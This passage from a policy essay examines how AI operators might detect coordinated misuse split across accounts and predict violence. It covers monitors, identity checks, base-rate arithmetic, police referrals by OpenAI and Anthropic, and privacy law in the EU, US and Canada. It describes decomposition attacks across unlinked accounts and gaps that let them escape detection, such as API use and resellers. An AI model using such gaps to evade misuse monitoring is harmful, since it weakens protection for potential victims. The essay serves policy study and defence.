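In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that uses no account information. They trained one network to place parts of the same harmful project near each other, even when the parts concern different subjects. A second network, which they left unchanged, checks for harmless requests that merely share a topic. On a simulated stream of requests, the system recognised more than 76% of harmful projects while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

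That would be under 2,000 mistakes per million requests. This rate can't be compared directly with 14,700 per million conversations, because a conversation can contain dozens of requests, each with its own chance of a mistake. The researchers also removed potentially unsafe questions from their harmless examples. A real service has to handle such questions, from nurses asking about overdoses and locksmiths asking about locks, so its error rate would probably be higher.

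### What identity checks would add

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (August 2026), Sun, Zhao and colleagues proved that no one can tell from the content of requests alone whether the people behind unlinked accounts are pooling their answers. Strong protection without too many wrongful refusals therefore requires further evidence, such as reliable identity information.

This result shows that a better language model and access to every user's text would not be enough for an operator to solve the whole problem. It is consistent with the results of Brown and colleagues, whose monitor works when the parts of an attack resemble one another and harmless requests mostly look different. It doesn't show how often real attacks would escape such a monitor, because the experiments used constructed traffic with many harmless requests for the same things the attacker needed.

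Sun and colleagues also mention alternatives to identity documents, namely payment, rate limits, and restrictions on what an agent can do with its tools. Tool restrictions don't require an operator to identify anyone, because an agent that can't reach outside a test environment is less dangerous whoever is using it. But they also make the agent less useful to honest customers, which is presumably one reason companies have turned to identity documents.

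Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked for identity documents from organisations that want to use its more advanced models through its programming interface. According to Wallstreetcn's Chinese article *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, the company accepts only physical documents, and each can verify one organisation every 90 days. These checks make each additional identity slower and more expensive to obtain. OpenAI tells users in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it occasionally asks for government identification and makes no exceptions.

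Anthropic began to introduce identity checks for Claude in 2026. According to its page *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks for a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie. It does not accept student cards or digital licences. Persona, an outside company, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them through Persona's system when needed, for example to review an appeal. One passage on the page limits the use of the data to confirming who someone is, but another also allows its use to meet the company's "legal and safety obligations". Linking a banned user's accounts could easily count as meeting those obligations, but it is hard to describe as confirming who someone is.

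Anthropic's identity checks cover only some users. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesman told reporters that the checks would apply to a small group whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that the revised policy doesn't apply to business customers or people who use the API. This leaves a gap if the checks are meant to catch coordinated agents, since agents often run through the API. Anthropic has a separate check for organisations, which must provide a registration number and a representative's photo ID.

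Intermediaries create a similar gap, because an operator may see a company that resells access to its model as one customer when thousands of people use the model through that company. On 20 November, OpenAI began screening third-party services that give users direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). This screening helps only if the reseller knows who its own users are.

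### The cost to anonymous users

Reliably identifying users would protect some innocent people. If an operator knew that forty similar conversations came from forty students, it would have less reason to treat them as one attacker. It could also rely more on each person's own record, as the checklist detector does, and compare fewer conversations from unrelated people. Identity checks reduce privacy, but without them the operator has to infer more from what users write, which also reduces privacy.

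Still, the loss of anonymity is serious and hard to undo. A person may ask a chatbot about an abortion, an abusive husband or a crime at work because no name is attached. Once a passport is attached to the account, a court order or a data breach can expose the name and the conversations together. Anthropic says it doesn't share identity data beyond its fraud-prevention partners, except where valid legal process requires it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, the facial geometry templates in the new policy may count as biometric data under some American state laws. If those templates leaked, people couldn't change their faces the way they can change a password.

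Some people would lose access. Refugees, teenagers and people who have fled home without their papers often have no valid physical document, and a rule against digital or temporary documents excludes more people. Others have documents but won't hand them over. Techzine reports that consumers may refuse Anthropic's check, but the consequences are unclear and could range from extra filters to a complete block.

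Checking everyone would be out of proportion to the problem. If one user in 100,000 took part in coordinated misuse, the operator would collect 99,999 innocent people's documents for each guilty person's. And the check might not stop the guilty person, because people who cooperate can each pass it honestly.

Checking only flagged users is gentler than checking everyone if the flags are accurate. If an operator used a cross-account monitor with a 1.47% false positive rate to decide whom to check, it could demand a passport in 14,700 of every million harmless conversations, sometimes because of what strangers had typed. This would combine the main drawback of content comparison with that of identity checks. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says that it does this.

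It makes more sense to attach the strongest checks to the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is for users of its most advanced security models. Since 1 September 2026, members have had to log in with a hardware passkey, a small physical device that proves the account holder is present, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. A passkey makes a stolen account much harder to use, so the operator has better reason to believe that the verified person is the one using it, but it doesn't reveal whether two accounts have the same owner.

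An arrangement like this puts the burden on security professionals, many of whom already identify themselves to clients and employers. It would still exclude some independent researchers who have good reasons to stay anonymous, unless they can use anonymous credentials to prove they are eligible without giving their names. But someone who wants to talk about an illness or a marriage doesn't need a model that can break into servers, so an operator can let that person stay anonymous without losing much protection against coordinated attacks.

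## Could combined signals identify a person about to commit violence?

When someone uses an assistant to break into a server, the requests are part of the crime, and the operator can read them. Someone planning a school shooting may type a few angry sentences and do everything else offline. The operator then has to guess from those sentences what the person will do, and far more people write about violence than commit it. People also write about violence when they draft thrillers, make bad jokes, or describe nightmares or things others did to them.

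Monitors for coordinated misuse depend on the parts of a campaign resembling one another, but people who commit serious violence often act alone and have little in common. They are also much rarer than the harmful conversations in Brown and colleagues' test, which made up about 1% of the total. Mistakes also do more harm, because a wrong report to the police can put an innocent person in jail.

### The arithmetic of a rare event

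Suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom will attack someone in the coming year. The operator has a detector that catches 90% of these future attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. This detector would be better than the monitors researchers have built for coordinated misuse.

It finds 90 of the 100 attackers. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,999,900 users, which is about 100,000 innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is dangerous is therefore

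90 / (90 + 100,000) ≈ 0.0009,

or 0.09%, about one in 1,100. The low base rate causes this, not a defect in the detector. If 1% of users were future attackers, about 90% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

The calculation also assumes that the detector checks each user only once. If it ran every day and its errors each day were independent of earlier ones, it would wrongly flag about 31 million people in a year. It would probably flag many of the same people repeatedly, so the total would be lower, but still well above 100,000.

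A second risk signal, such as another user's statement that this person has been talking about an attack, would shorten the list. Suppose such a statement exists for half of future attackers and for one in 200 other people, which makes it 100 times more likely for an attacker. If the two signals are independent, requiring both leaves 45 attackers and 500 innocent people, so about 8% of the people still on the list are attackers.

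Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the same answer in a form that is easier to extend. It uses odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each independent signal multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the signal is for an attacker than for anyone else. The starting odds are about one to a million, the detector's ratio is 0.9/0.001, or 900, and the second signal's ratio is 100:

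(1/1,000,000) × 900 × 100 = 0.09.

Odds of 0.09 correspond to a probability of 0.09/1.09, or about 8%. A third independent signal as strong as the second would raise the probability to 90%.

So a few pieces of information from different people can add up to a strong case, even when each is too weak to justify anything on its own. But requiring a second signal excludes anyone who lacks it. By that stage the operator has missed 55 of the 100 attackers, and if it also required a third signal that only half of the remaining 45 showed, it would miss more than three quarters of all the attackers.

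### When the signals overlap

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent. Among harmless people, those who set off the first signal must be no more likely than others to set off the second, and the same must be true among attackers.

Real signals often have a common cause. A horror writer's drafts may trigger the detector and also alarm a friend, who mentions it to the assistant. Suppose a quarter of the wrongly flagged people have a friend who does this, instead of one in 200. The second signal is then only twice as likely for attackers on the list as for innocent people on it, and it removes far fewer of the innocent.

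| Stage of the invented example | Attackers | Innocent people | Chance that a person on the list is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| After the detector | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| After a second, independent signal | 45 | 500 | 8% |
| After a second, overlapping signal | 45 | 25,000 | 0.2% |

A rumour produces a much larger error. Imagine that five pupils each tell an assistant that a boy in their year is going to bring a gun to school, and that each statement alone has a likelihood ratio of 100. A system that treated the statements as independent would start from odds of one in a million, multiply them by 100 five times, and calculate a 99.99% probability that the boy is dangerous. But if all five pupils read the same anonymous post, their statements amount to roughly one piece of evidence, and the probability is about 0.01%.

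Account linking would help if one spiteful pupil had written all five messages, but not if they came from five real pupils who believe what they read. Somebody would have to read the conversations closely, and probably ask the pupils how they know, to find out that their statements have one source.

The hypothetical case of the woman whose former partner asks about her shifts is better in this respect, because the two conversations come from people who know different things. But a bitter separation alone could produce both a frightened accusation and innocent questions about who will be where.

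The operator would also need to estimate the likelihood ratios, and it has data on very few attackers. If a detector recognised nine out of ten known attackers, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to nearly 100%. Measuring how two signals overlap would take far more than ten cases.

### Evidence from terrorism, school attacks and suicide

After the attacks of September 2001, a committee of the US National Research Council, which advised the American government on science, studied whether data mining could identify terrorists automatically. The committee assessed existing methods and did not test a system of its own. Its 2008 report, *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists*, concluded that automatic identification was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". Credit card companies can train a fraud detector on many confirmed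 frauds, but there are few terrorist attacks to learn from, and the next plot may not look like the last.

The committee distinguished between searching a whole population for a suspicious pattern and starting with a person whom investigators already have reason to suspect. It was much more sceptical of the pattern search, and thought its results should at most help people decide where to look. Language models can interpret a conversation far better than software could in 2008, so the committee might be less pessimistic today about how well a detector could interpret what people say. But attackers are still rare, and there are still few examples of them to learn from.

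Starting with a suspect doesn't change the final odds either, because they don't depend on the order in which signals arrive. But if the operator looks for a second signal only after finding a first, it examines the conversations of 100,000 people in the invented example instead of 100 million.

Some findings from research on school attackers seem to favour combining what different people know. The final report of the Safe School Initiative, published in 2002 by the US Secret Service and the Department of Education, covered 37 school attacks by 41 attackers between 1974 and 2000. It drew on police, school and court records and on interviews with ten of the attackers. In 81% of the attacks, at least one other person knew beforehand that the attacker was considering or planning it, and in 59% more than one person did. Those who knew were nearly always other young people. Few attackers had threatened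 their target directly.

If these attackers' friends had all confided in the same AI service, its operator might have had several pieces of information about the plans. But the study started with people who had attacked, so it can show how often attackers reveal their plans but not how often people who say such things go on to attack. If one in 1,000 of the roughly 50 million pupils in US public schools made a remark in a year that a classmate took for a plan, there would be 50,000 such remarks, compared with fewer than two attackers a year in the Secret Service's sample. And when several friends know of a plan, they have often heard about it from the attacker or from one another, so their statements overlap.

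Unlike a detector, the friends know the person and can judge whether he meant it. *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021), a later Secret Service study of 67 failed school plots, found that classmates who spoke up played a large part in exposing the plots. An assistant can encourage a worried pupil to tell an adult, and help with what to say, without comparing the conversation with anyone else's.

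Researchers have much more data on suicide than on mass violence because suicide is far more common, but it is still hard to predict. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 17 studies containing 64 statistical models, which relied largely on medical records. Most of the models ranked people by risk well, but in most of those that predicted deaths, no more than 1% of the people classed as high risk died by suicide during the study. In the United States, about 14 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, which is 140 times the rate of attackers in the invented example.

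Online platforms have published less. Facebook began using software in 2017 to find posts by people who might harm themselves, and a year later Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, reported that it had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people. That figure doesn't measure how many of them were in danger, or how many people in danger the software missed. OpenAI's test of its safety summaries measured whether ChatGPT gave safer answers in difficult conversations, but not whether the system had picked out the right people.

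### Milder responses to weaker signals

An operator doesn't have to call the police about everyone it flags, and it can reasonably require less evidence for a gentler response. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged person is dangerous, *B* the good done by acting if the person is dangerous, and *C* the harm done by acting if the person is not. On average, acting does more good than harm when

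*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Offering a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does almost no harm. If that harm is one ten-thousandth of the good the offer does for someone who needs it, the threshold for making the offer is about 0.01%, and even the first detector's 0.09% exceeds it.

Someone could defend police visits in the same way. If preventing a massacre is worth a thousand unnecessary visits, the threshold is about 0.1%, and the first detector very nearly reaches it. This is a serious argument because a massacre does so much harm. But *B* is the good that a visit actually does, which is less than the good of preventing a massacre, because officers may find no grounds to act or the person may attack anyway. Police who received 100,000 reports, nearly all about harmless people, would also stop treating them as urgent. Users who heard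 about the visits would stop confiding in the assistant, including some whom it might have talked out of violence.

Having employees read flagged chats is a more promising intermediate step. At 15 minutes each, 100,000 flags would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 full-time reviewers for a year, which a large company can afford. If the reviewers dismissed 99% of the innocent people and kept 90% of the attackers, 81 attackers and 1,000 innocent people would remain. About 7.5% of those still flagged would then be attackers, which is nearly as good as the result with the independent second signal and doesn't require searching other users' conversations.

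Real reviewers would probably do worse, since they read the same words that caused the software's mistakes. They may also have too little time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with millions of ChatGPT messages. Reviewers also can't fix a bad decision by their superiors, as the Tumbler Ridge case may show.

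Some responses to signs of violence require neither human review nor the user's name. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI is giving ChatGPT the ability to end a chat when a user seems fixated on seriously harming someone. If this happens several times, the company may pause the account. Since July 2026, it has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. A novelist writing about violence would be frustrated if a chat were closed, but could start another.

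People who need help are also easier to identify than people about to commit violence, because there are far more of them. If one user in 1,000 were seriously considering suicide, and the hypothetical detector were equally accurate at recognising them, nearly half of its flags would be correct. It could therefore be quite good for deciding whom to offer support, even though it is nearly useless for finding killers. The assistant can offer that support based on the user's own words. If it did so because of something a friend had typed elsewhere, the user might well realise that someone had been talking about them.

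### What a single account can set off

Operators already refer people to the police based on what appears in one account. On 26 September 2026, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had got a new gun. Drawing on the arrest report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its reviewers read them, the company told the police, and deputies arrested her at her home. According to the sheriff, she said she used AI like a diary. Court records list a felony charge dated 30 September for a written threat of a mass shooting or terrorism, and the court set her arraignment for 2 November.

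If a user makes a threat and then says she has bought a gun, the two statements aren't independent evidence, because they come from the same person in the same state of mind. Most reviewers would find the combination alarming, but if the threat was only venting, the statement about the gun may be too. A purchase record would be better evidence because it wouldn't depend on her word. A conviction for making the threat wouldn't show that the prediction of violence was right.

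Anthropic has also reported threats against itself. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) summarises police records that the San Francisco Standard reviewed. The company made at least nine reports to the city's police in 2026, and five concerned threats in conversations with Claude or customer support. It gave the police identifying details in all five cases, even when its own security staff doubted the threat.

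In one of these cases, a user said in July that they would bring explosives to the company's headquarters that afternoon. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and the emergency number, and Anthropic reported the user the next day. The analyst who spoke to the police didn't think the threat was credible.

In August another user wrote that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "in his sights". He later said he had been joking. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, notes that the user wrote this on a Friday and the company told the police the following Tuesday. As of 4 September the police had not arrested him. Brinsa doesn't think Anthropic should have stayed silent, and points out that a few days later guards in the company's lobby stopped a man who said an executive would be killed. But Brinsa criticizes Anthropic for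 not publishing its threshold for a referral, or what happens to conversations that fall short of it.

A third case shows what a useful second signal looks like. In June, a man in Oklahoma who was angry about a refund wrote in a support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. According to The San Francisco Focal, a security employee ran a background check, found a history of violent crime, and judged the threat credible. Court records don't depend on the man's mood that day, so they are much closer to independent evidence than another angry message would be. The employee found them without looking at any other user's chats. The man told the Standard that the company had done what it should, and he still uses Claude.

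All of these reports concern people who threatened the company judging them, so we can learn little from them about how it treats threats to strangers. They also don't cover every referral. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) describes a man in South Korea who threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a chat. The company passed his messages and details to the FBI, and the police who visited him found no dangerous materials.

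A Brazilian case is the best argument for referral and also shows most clearly the harm a mistake could do. OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and the FBI told the Brazilian authorities. According to Bahia Notícias' *Pai é preso após usar ChatGPT para planejar assassinato do próprio filho*, the police arrested him the day before he allegedly meant to act. If the allegation is true, the referral may have saved the boy's life.

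The farmer spent 54 days in custody. He left with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. He was released because the investigation was delayed, Demirel (2026) reports in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi*, so his release is not evidence of innocence. But his lawyer denies that he is guilty, and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, a court can't easily distinguish a plan from a story the chatbot was helping him write. Experts who spoke to BBC News Brasil for Diniz's *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (2026) also stressed the need to see whole conversations. If he is innocent, he lost nearly two months of freedom and contact with his child because of what he typed to a chatbot.

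Cases that reach the newspapers may not be typical, and the companies have released very little data that could be used to check. On 30 October, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not break the total down by country or type of threat, say how many arrests or charges followed, or give a figure for any earlier quarter. Its evidence was links to two news stories, one about the Brazilian farmer and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida. If 8% of the people referred were dangerous, as in the invented example, 200 referrals would include about 16 dangerous people. The real share could be much higher or lower.

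OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation and 28 emergency government requests for data between January and June 2026, but it gives no count of referrals over violence.

Counting outcomes would be harder than counting referrals. If the police visit someone who then never attacks anyone, they may have prevented a murder or frightened a harmless person, and usually nobody can tell which. It would still help to know how often officers found a weapon or preparations for an attack, how often they closed the case after one conversation, and how many people who committed serious violence had used the service without being reported. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, but has not committed to including any of these figures.

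## What does the law allow, and what does it require?

No general U.S. federal law required OpenAI to tell the FBI about the Brazilian farmer, or Anthropic to report the woman in Florida. The companies chose to do so. Whether the law would also have allowed them to search other users' chats for more evidence is a separate question.

The law has separate rules for when a company may compare records inside its own systems, when it may disclose what it finds to the police or to a person in danger, and when a statute or a court can require it to do either. A company might therefore be allowed to compare two conversations but not to tell the person in danger what they contain. It might also have to report a threat it knows about but have no duty to look for one.

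| Threats of violence | European Union | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing records internally | Needs a legal basis, which a search of everyone's chats would probably lack | Mostly lawful if the company keeps its own promises and follows state law | Needs an appropriate purpose, and consent or an exception |
| Disclosing the result | Lawful in individual cases | Lawful to the authorities in an emergency, though the statute may not cover chatbots | Lawful to the authorities, or to someone who needs it in an emergency |
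| Duty to report | Yes, for "hosting" services that become aware of a threat to life | No general federal duty, but possible liability under state law | None in Bill C-34, which is still before Parliament |
| Duty to search | No | No | No |

### Users A and B under European law

In an invented case, user A tells an assistant that her former partner, user B, has threatened her, and B uses his own account to ask when her shift ends. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, treats information about an identifiable person as that person's data, whoever supplied it. A's message is therefore partly B's data, and would be even if he had never used the service. The regulation exempts purely personal activity, so A may write what she likes about B, but this exemption doesn't cover the company. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending parts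 of the regulation, including its rules on automated decisions, in a package called the Digital Omnibus.

A company must collect data for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. A wrote to get advice, and B to get a timetable. The company could argue that its privacy notice also lists safety as a purpose, as Google's does for detecting fraud and abuse. That is a fairly good reason to check whether B is misusing the service, but a poor reason to extract the names of everyone users mention in case two of them match.

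If the matching is a new purpose, the company has to consider how closely it relates to the original purpose, the setting in which people gave the data, how sensitive the data is, how the matching might affect those people, and what safeguards exist. Of these factors, only good safeguards would count in the company's favour. A and B thought their conversations were private, and the police might visit B.

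The company also needs one of the regulation's six legal bases. Consent would be the simplest, but A can consent only to the use of her own data, and B is unlikely to agree. A more plausible basis is "legitimate interests", which allows a company to use data when this is necessary for its own or someone else's interests, and the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh those interests. A's safety is clearly such an interest.

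In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), however, the EU's Court of Justice held that a commercial social network cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in sharing information with the police to prevent or prosecute crime, because this is unrelated to its business. An AI company could answer that stopping people from using its assistant to stalk someone is part of its business. This argument supports looking closely at B's requests much more than it supports indexing what millions of people say about one another.

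The regulation also permits processing that is necessary to protect someone's "vital interests", essentially their life. In the same judgment, the court refused to let a commercial operator rely on this basis in a purely abstract and preventive way. So the company could use it once a reviewer had seen signs that A was in real danger, but not to scan everyone's chats to find someone like her.

Data minimisation, the rule that a company may use only the data it needs for its purpose, favours a narrower design. Suppose A reports the threat and gives her former partner's email address. The company could look up that one account and have a reviewer read its recent chats, without extracting anyone else's name. This would be much easier to defend than comparing everyone's conversations. But it would let anyone who knew an email address trigger a search of somebody else's chats, so the company would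 need some evidence from A first, such as a threatening message or a court order.

The regulation forbids processing some kinds of data, including data about health and sex life, unless a listed exception applies. A's account of the relationship may reveal such details about her, and a search through everyone's chats would process them for millions of people. The exception for protecting life applies only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent, and both A and B are able to. The exception for a substantial public interest requires a specific EU or national law. Ordinary monitoring of single accounts raises the same problem, and companies do it anyway, so the ban seems less absolute in practice than its wording suggests.

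A also accuses B of something that would be a crime in many countries. A company may process data about criminal offences only under official control or where a law authorises it. British law, which is based on the same regulation, includes alleged offences. The EU text doesn't mention allegations, so a company could argue that the restriction doesn't cover them.

If software alone decided to ban B or report him, the regulation's limits on purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects would probably apply. Having an employee approve whatever the software recommends might not avoid those limits. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about German credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else draws heavily on it to decide. Making the assistant quietly more careful with B probably wouldn't affect him seriously enough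 for these limits to apply.

Before starting, the company would have to assess the risks to the people concerned. The official guidelines on these assessments list nine warning signs and state that two are usually enough to make an assessment necessary. A system that matched A's conversation with B's could easily have five: it scores people, combines their data in ways they don't expect, uses sensitive details, works on a large scale and applies new technology. If the assessment left a high risk that the company couldn't reduce, it would have to consult the data protection authority before going ahead.

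B also has a right to a copy of his data, which would include A's accusation. The company may withhold what would harm the rights of others, and here it certainly should. But if B can see that something is missing, he may guess who wrote it.

European law would therefore probably prohibit a general index of who says what about whom, but it could still allow a specific check after a credible alarm. It is more permissive about monitoring for coordinated cyberattacks, because preventing fraud and protecting networks are legitimate interests under the regulation's preamble.

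### Comparing records in the United States and Canada

American federal law restricts internal comparison much less. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access stored messages without authorisation, but exempts access that the service provider authorises. There is no general federal privacy statute like the GDPR. California's consumer privacy law requires a use of data to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers about privacy. Much therefore depends on what the company has promised, and one that compares users' chats after saying it never does is at greater legal risk than one that promised nothing.

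Canada's law is closer to Europe's. PIPEDA, the federal law on how businesses use personal information, generally requires consent and a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. In May 2026, the federal privacy commissioner and his counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published findings on how OpenAI had trained its older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI hadn't obtained valid consent.

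Part of the investigation's reasoning applies to comparing users' chats, although it didn't cover monitoring users or reporting them to the police. The commissioners accepted that training on chats served a legitimate need and that its benefits were proportionate to the remaining risk. But three of the four offices found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent, because chats could contain sensitive details and users wouldn't have expected this use. Most users probably don't expect a company to compare their chats with a stranger's either. The commissioners also counted "opinions or rumours about individuals" as personal information, so A's story about B would be B's personal information in Canada too.

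PIPEDA would let the company use information without consent to deal with an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. Another exception would let it do so to investigate a breach of the law, if it came across the information in the course of its activities and reasonably believes the information could be useful. Both exceptions seem to require a particular emergency or offence, so like the European rules they are better suited to following up a warning than to searching everyone's chats for one.

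Bill C-36, introduced on 15 June 2026, would replace these rules with the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. According to Blaney McMurtry (2026), a Canadian law firm, companies would have to consider whether a use of data is effective, whether a less intrusive alternative offers comparable benefits at comparable cost, and whether the loss of privacy is proportionate. A cross-account monitor that caught only slightly more than a good single-conversation monitor could fail the second test. The bill would also let companies use some information without consent for specified business activities.

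Another part of C-36 could affect a company that compares chats after removing names. *Bill C-36* (2026), from Canada's Department of Justice, explains that the new act would make it an offence to re-identify information that a company has de-identified, with exceptions such as security testing. If software found two worrying chats that seemed to be about the same man, an employee would need to be sure that an exception applied before restoring his name.

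The Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026) records no debate on the bill after its introduction. In September, Rijo (2026) wrote in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* that the autumn session would decide the bill's fate. Until the bill passes, PIPEDA applies.

### Telling the police, or telling the person in danger

The preamble to the GDPR treats reporting a possible crime or a threat to public security to the authorities as a legitimate interest, whether in one case or in several about the same threat. This is probably compatible with the *Meta* judgment, despite the apparent conflict, because the court was considering a network that processed nearly everyone's data in bulk, while the preamble describes a company that has come across something specific. To warn A directly, the company could rely on her vital interests, but it should reveal no more than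 she needs to protect herself.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally forbids the services it covers from disclosing the contents of a customer's messages. It makes an exception if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. The exception allows disclosure only to "a governmental entity" and doesn't require it.

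A is not a governmental entity, so if the Act applies, this exception wouldn't allow the company to show her what B asked, even though her life may be at risk. The company could tell the police, who could then warn her. The Act is less strict about records that don't reveal the content of messages, so the company might be able to tell A that B has an account, but this would hardly help her.

It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it for services that let people send and receive communications, such as email, and for services that store or process data for the public. A chatbot doesn't fit well into the first category because the user is writing to the company's machine, not to another person. The company could argue that it is the intended recipient of the message, and a recipient may generally pass a message on.

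A chatbot fits the second category better, since it stores and processes what customers send. But the Act protects material held by such services only if the company isn't authorised to access it for any purpose beyond storage and processing. A company that reserves the right to train new models on users' chats may have put those chats outside this protection.

If the Act doesn't apply, its ban on disclosure and its emergency requirement don't apply either. The company would be bound mainly by its own privacy policy and state law. Users would have less protection, but the company might warn A.

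Under PIPEDA, a Canadian company may on its own initiative tell a government institution about a breach of the law that it reasonably believes is about to happen. In an emergency, it may also tell anyone who needs the information, which would include A. But it must then notify the person the information is about, in writing and without delay. Here, the company would have to tell a suspected stalker in writing that it had just warned his target, which could easily put her in more danger.

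According to the justice department's statement, *Bill C-36* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) would not change the rules on disclosure to government institutions, including those on voluntary reports. The bill also has a section on emergency disclosure. Legislators could let the company delay its letter to B in cases like this one.

### Duties to report without duties to search

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries, comes closest to a general duty to report violence. Under Article 18, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. Article 8 forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users store or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. According to the preamble, the Act also gives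 companies no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes.

The duty to report under Article 18 depends on awareness. A reviewer who reads a credible threat is aware of it, but it's much less clear that a classifier score of 0.6 makes the company aware of one. A company that never compares A's chat with B's may have nothing definite to report. Comparing them can create a duty to report, because Article 18 may well apply once a reviewer has read both.

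Article 18 may not cover chatbots. The Act defines hosting as storing information that users provide, at their request. A chatbot that keeps a user's chat history does this, so a court could reasonably treat the stored prompts as hosted. The chatbot's replies are harder to fit the definition, because the company's own model writes them. Some chatbots also search the web, but classifying one as a search engine wouldn't by itself bring it under Article 18, which applies to hosting services.

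Under section 138 of the German criminal code, anyone who credibly learns of a planned murder while it can still be prevented, and fails to report it in time, can go to prison for up to five years. Warning the intended victim satisfies the duty. The section applies to people in general, so it could apply to an employee who reads a chat.

US federal law requires a provider that obtains actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. A large company can be fined up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly fails to report. Under the same statute, companies don't have to search for the material, but many do.

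The law doesn't require companies to search users' chats, which protects criminal cases as well as privacy. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government but doesn't restrict private companies acting on their own. If a company reads a user's chats for its own reasons and hands over what it finds, prosecutors can normally use it. If the government made the company search, a court may treat the company as a government agent and exclude the evidence because nobody had a warrant.

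A government request can bring a private search under the Fourth Amendment even if nobody is forced to comply. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests by private railways, under rules that permitted some tests without requiring them, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing and made clear that it wanted the tests done. The court upheld the tests as reasonable. If a law pressed AI companies to compare everyone's conversations, those searches would also have to be reasonable, and private conversations reveal far more than a urine sample taken from a train driver after an accident.

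Police may also need a warrant to read reported chats if no one at the company has read them first. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a user's email attachments to known abuse images, but no employee had looked at them. A federal appeals court held that the police needed a warrant to open them. Other appeals courts have accepted similar warrantless searches, because an exact match leaves little doubt about what the file contains. A cross-account monitor's report that two conversations are probably about the same woman is far less certain.

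### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

Courts can also create duties. The best-known example began in August 1969, when Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist in confidence that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they soon released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later he killed her.

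Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the state's Supreme Court ruled that they had a case. People usually have no legal duty to control what others do, but the court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. If a therapist determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, this might mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else. The court said confidentiality must give way when disclosure is necessary to prevent danger to others.

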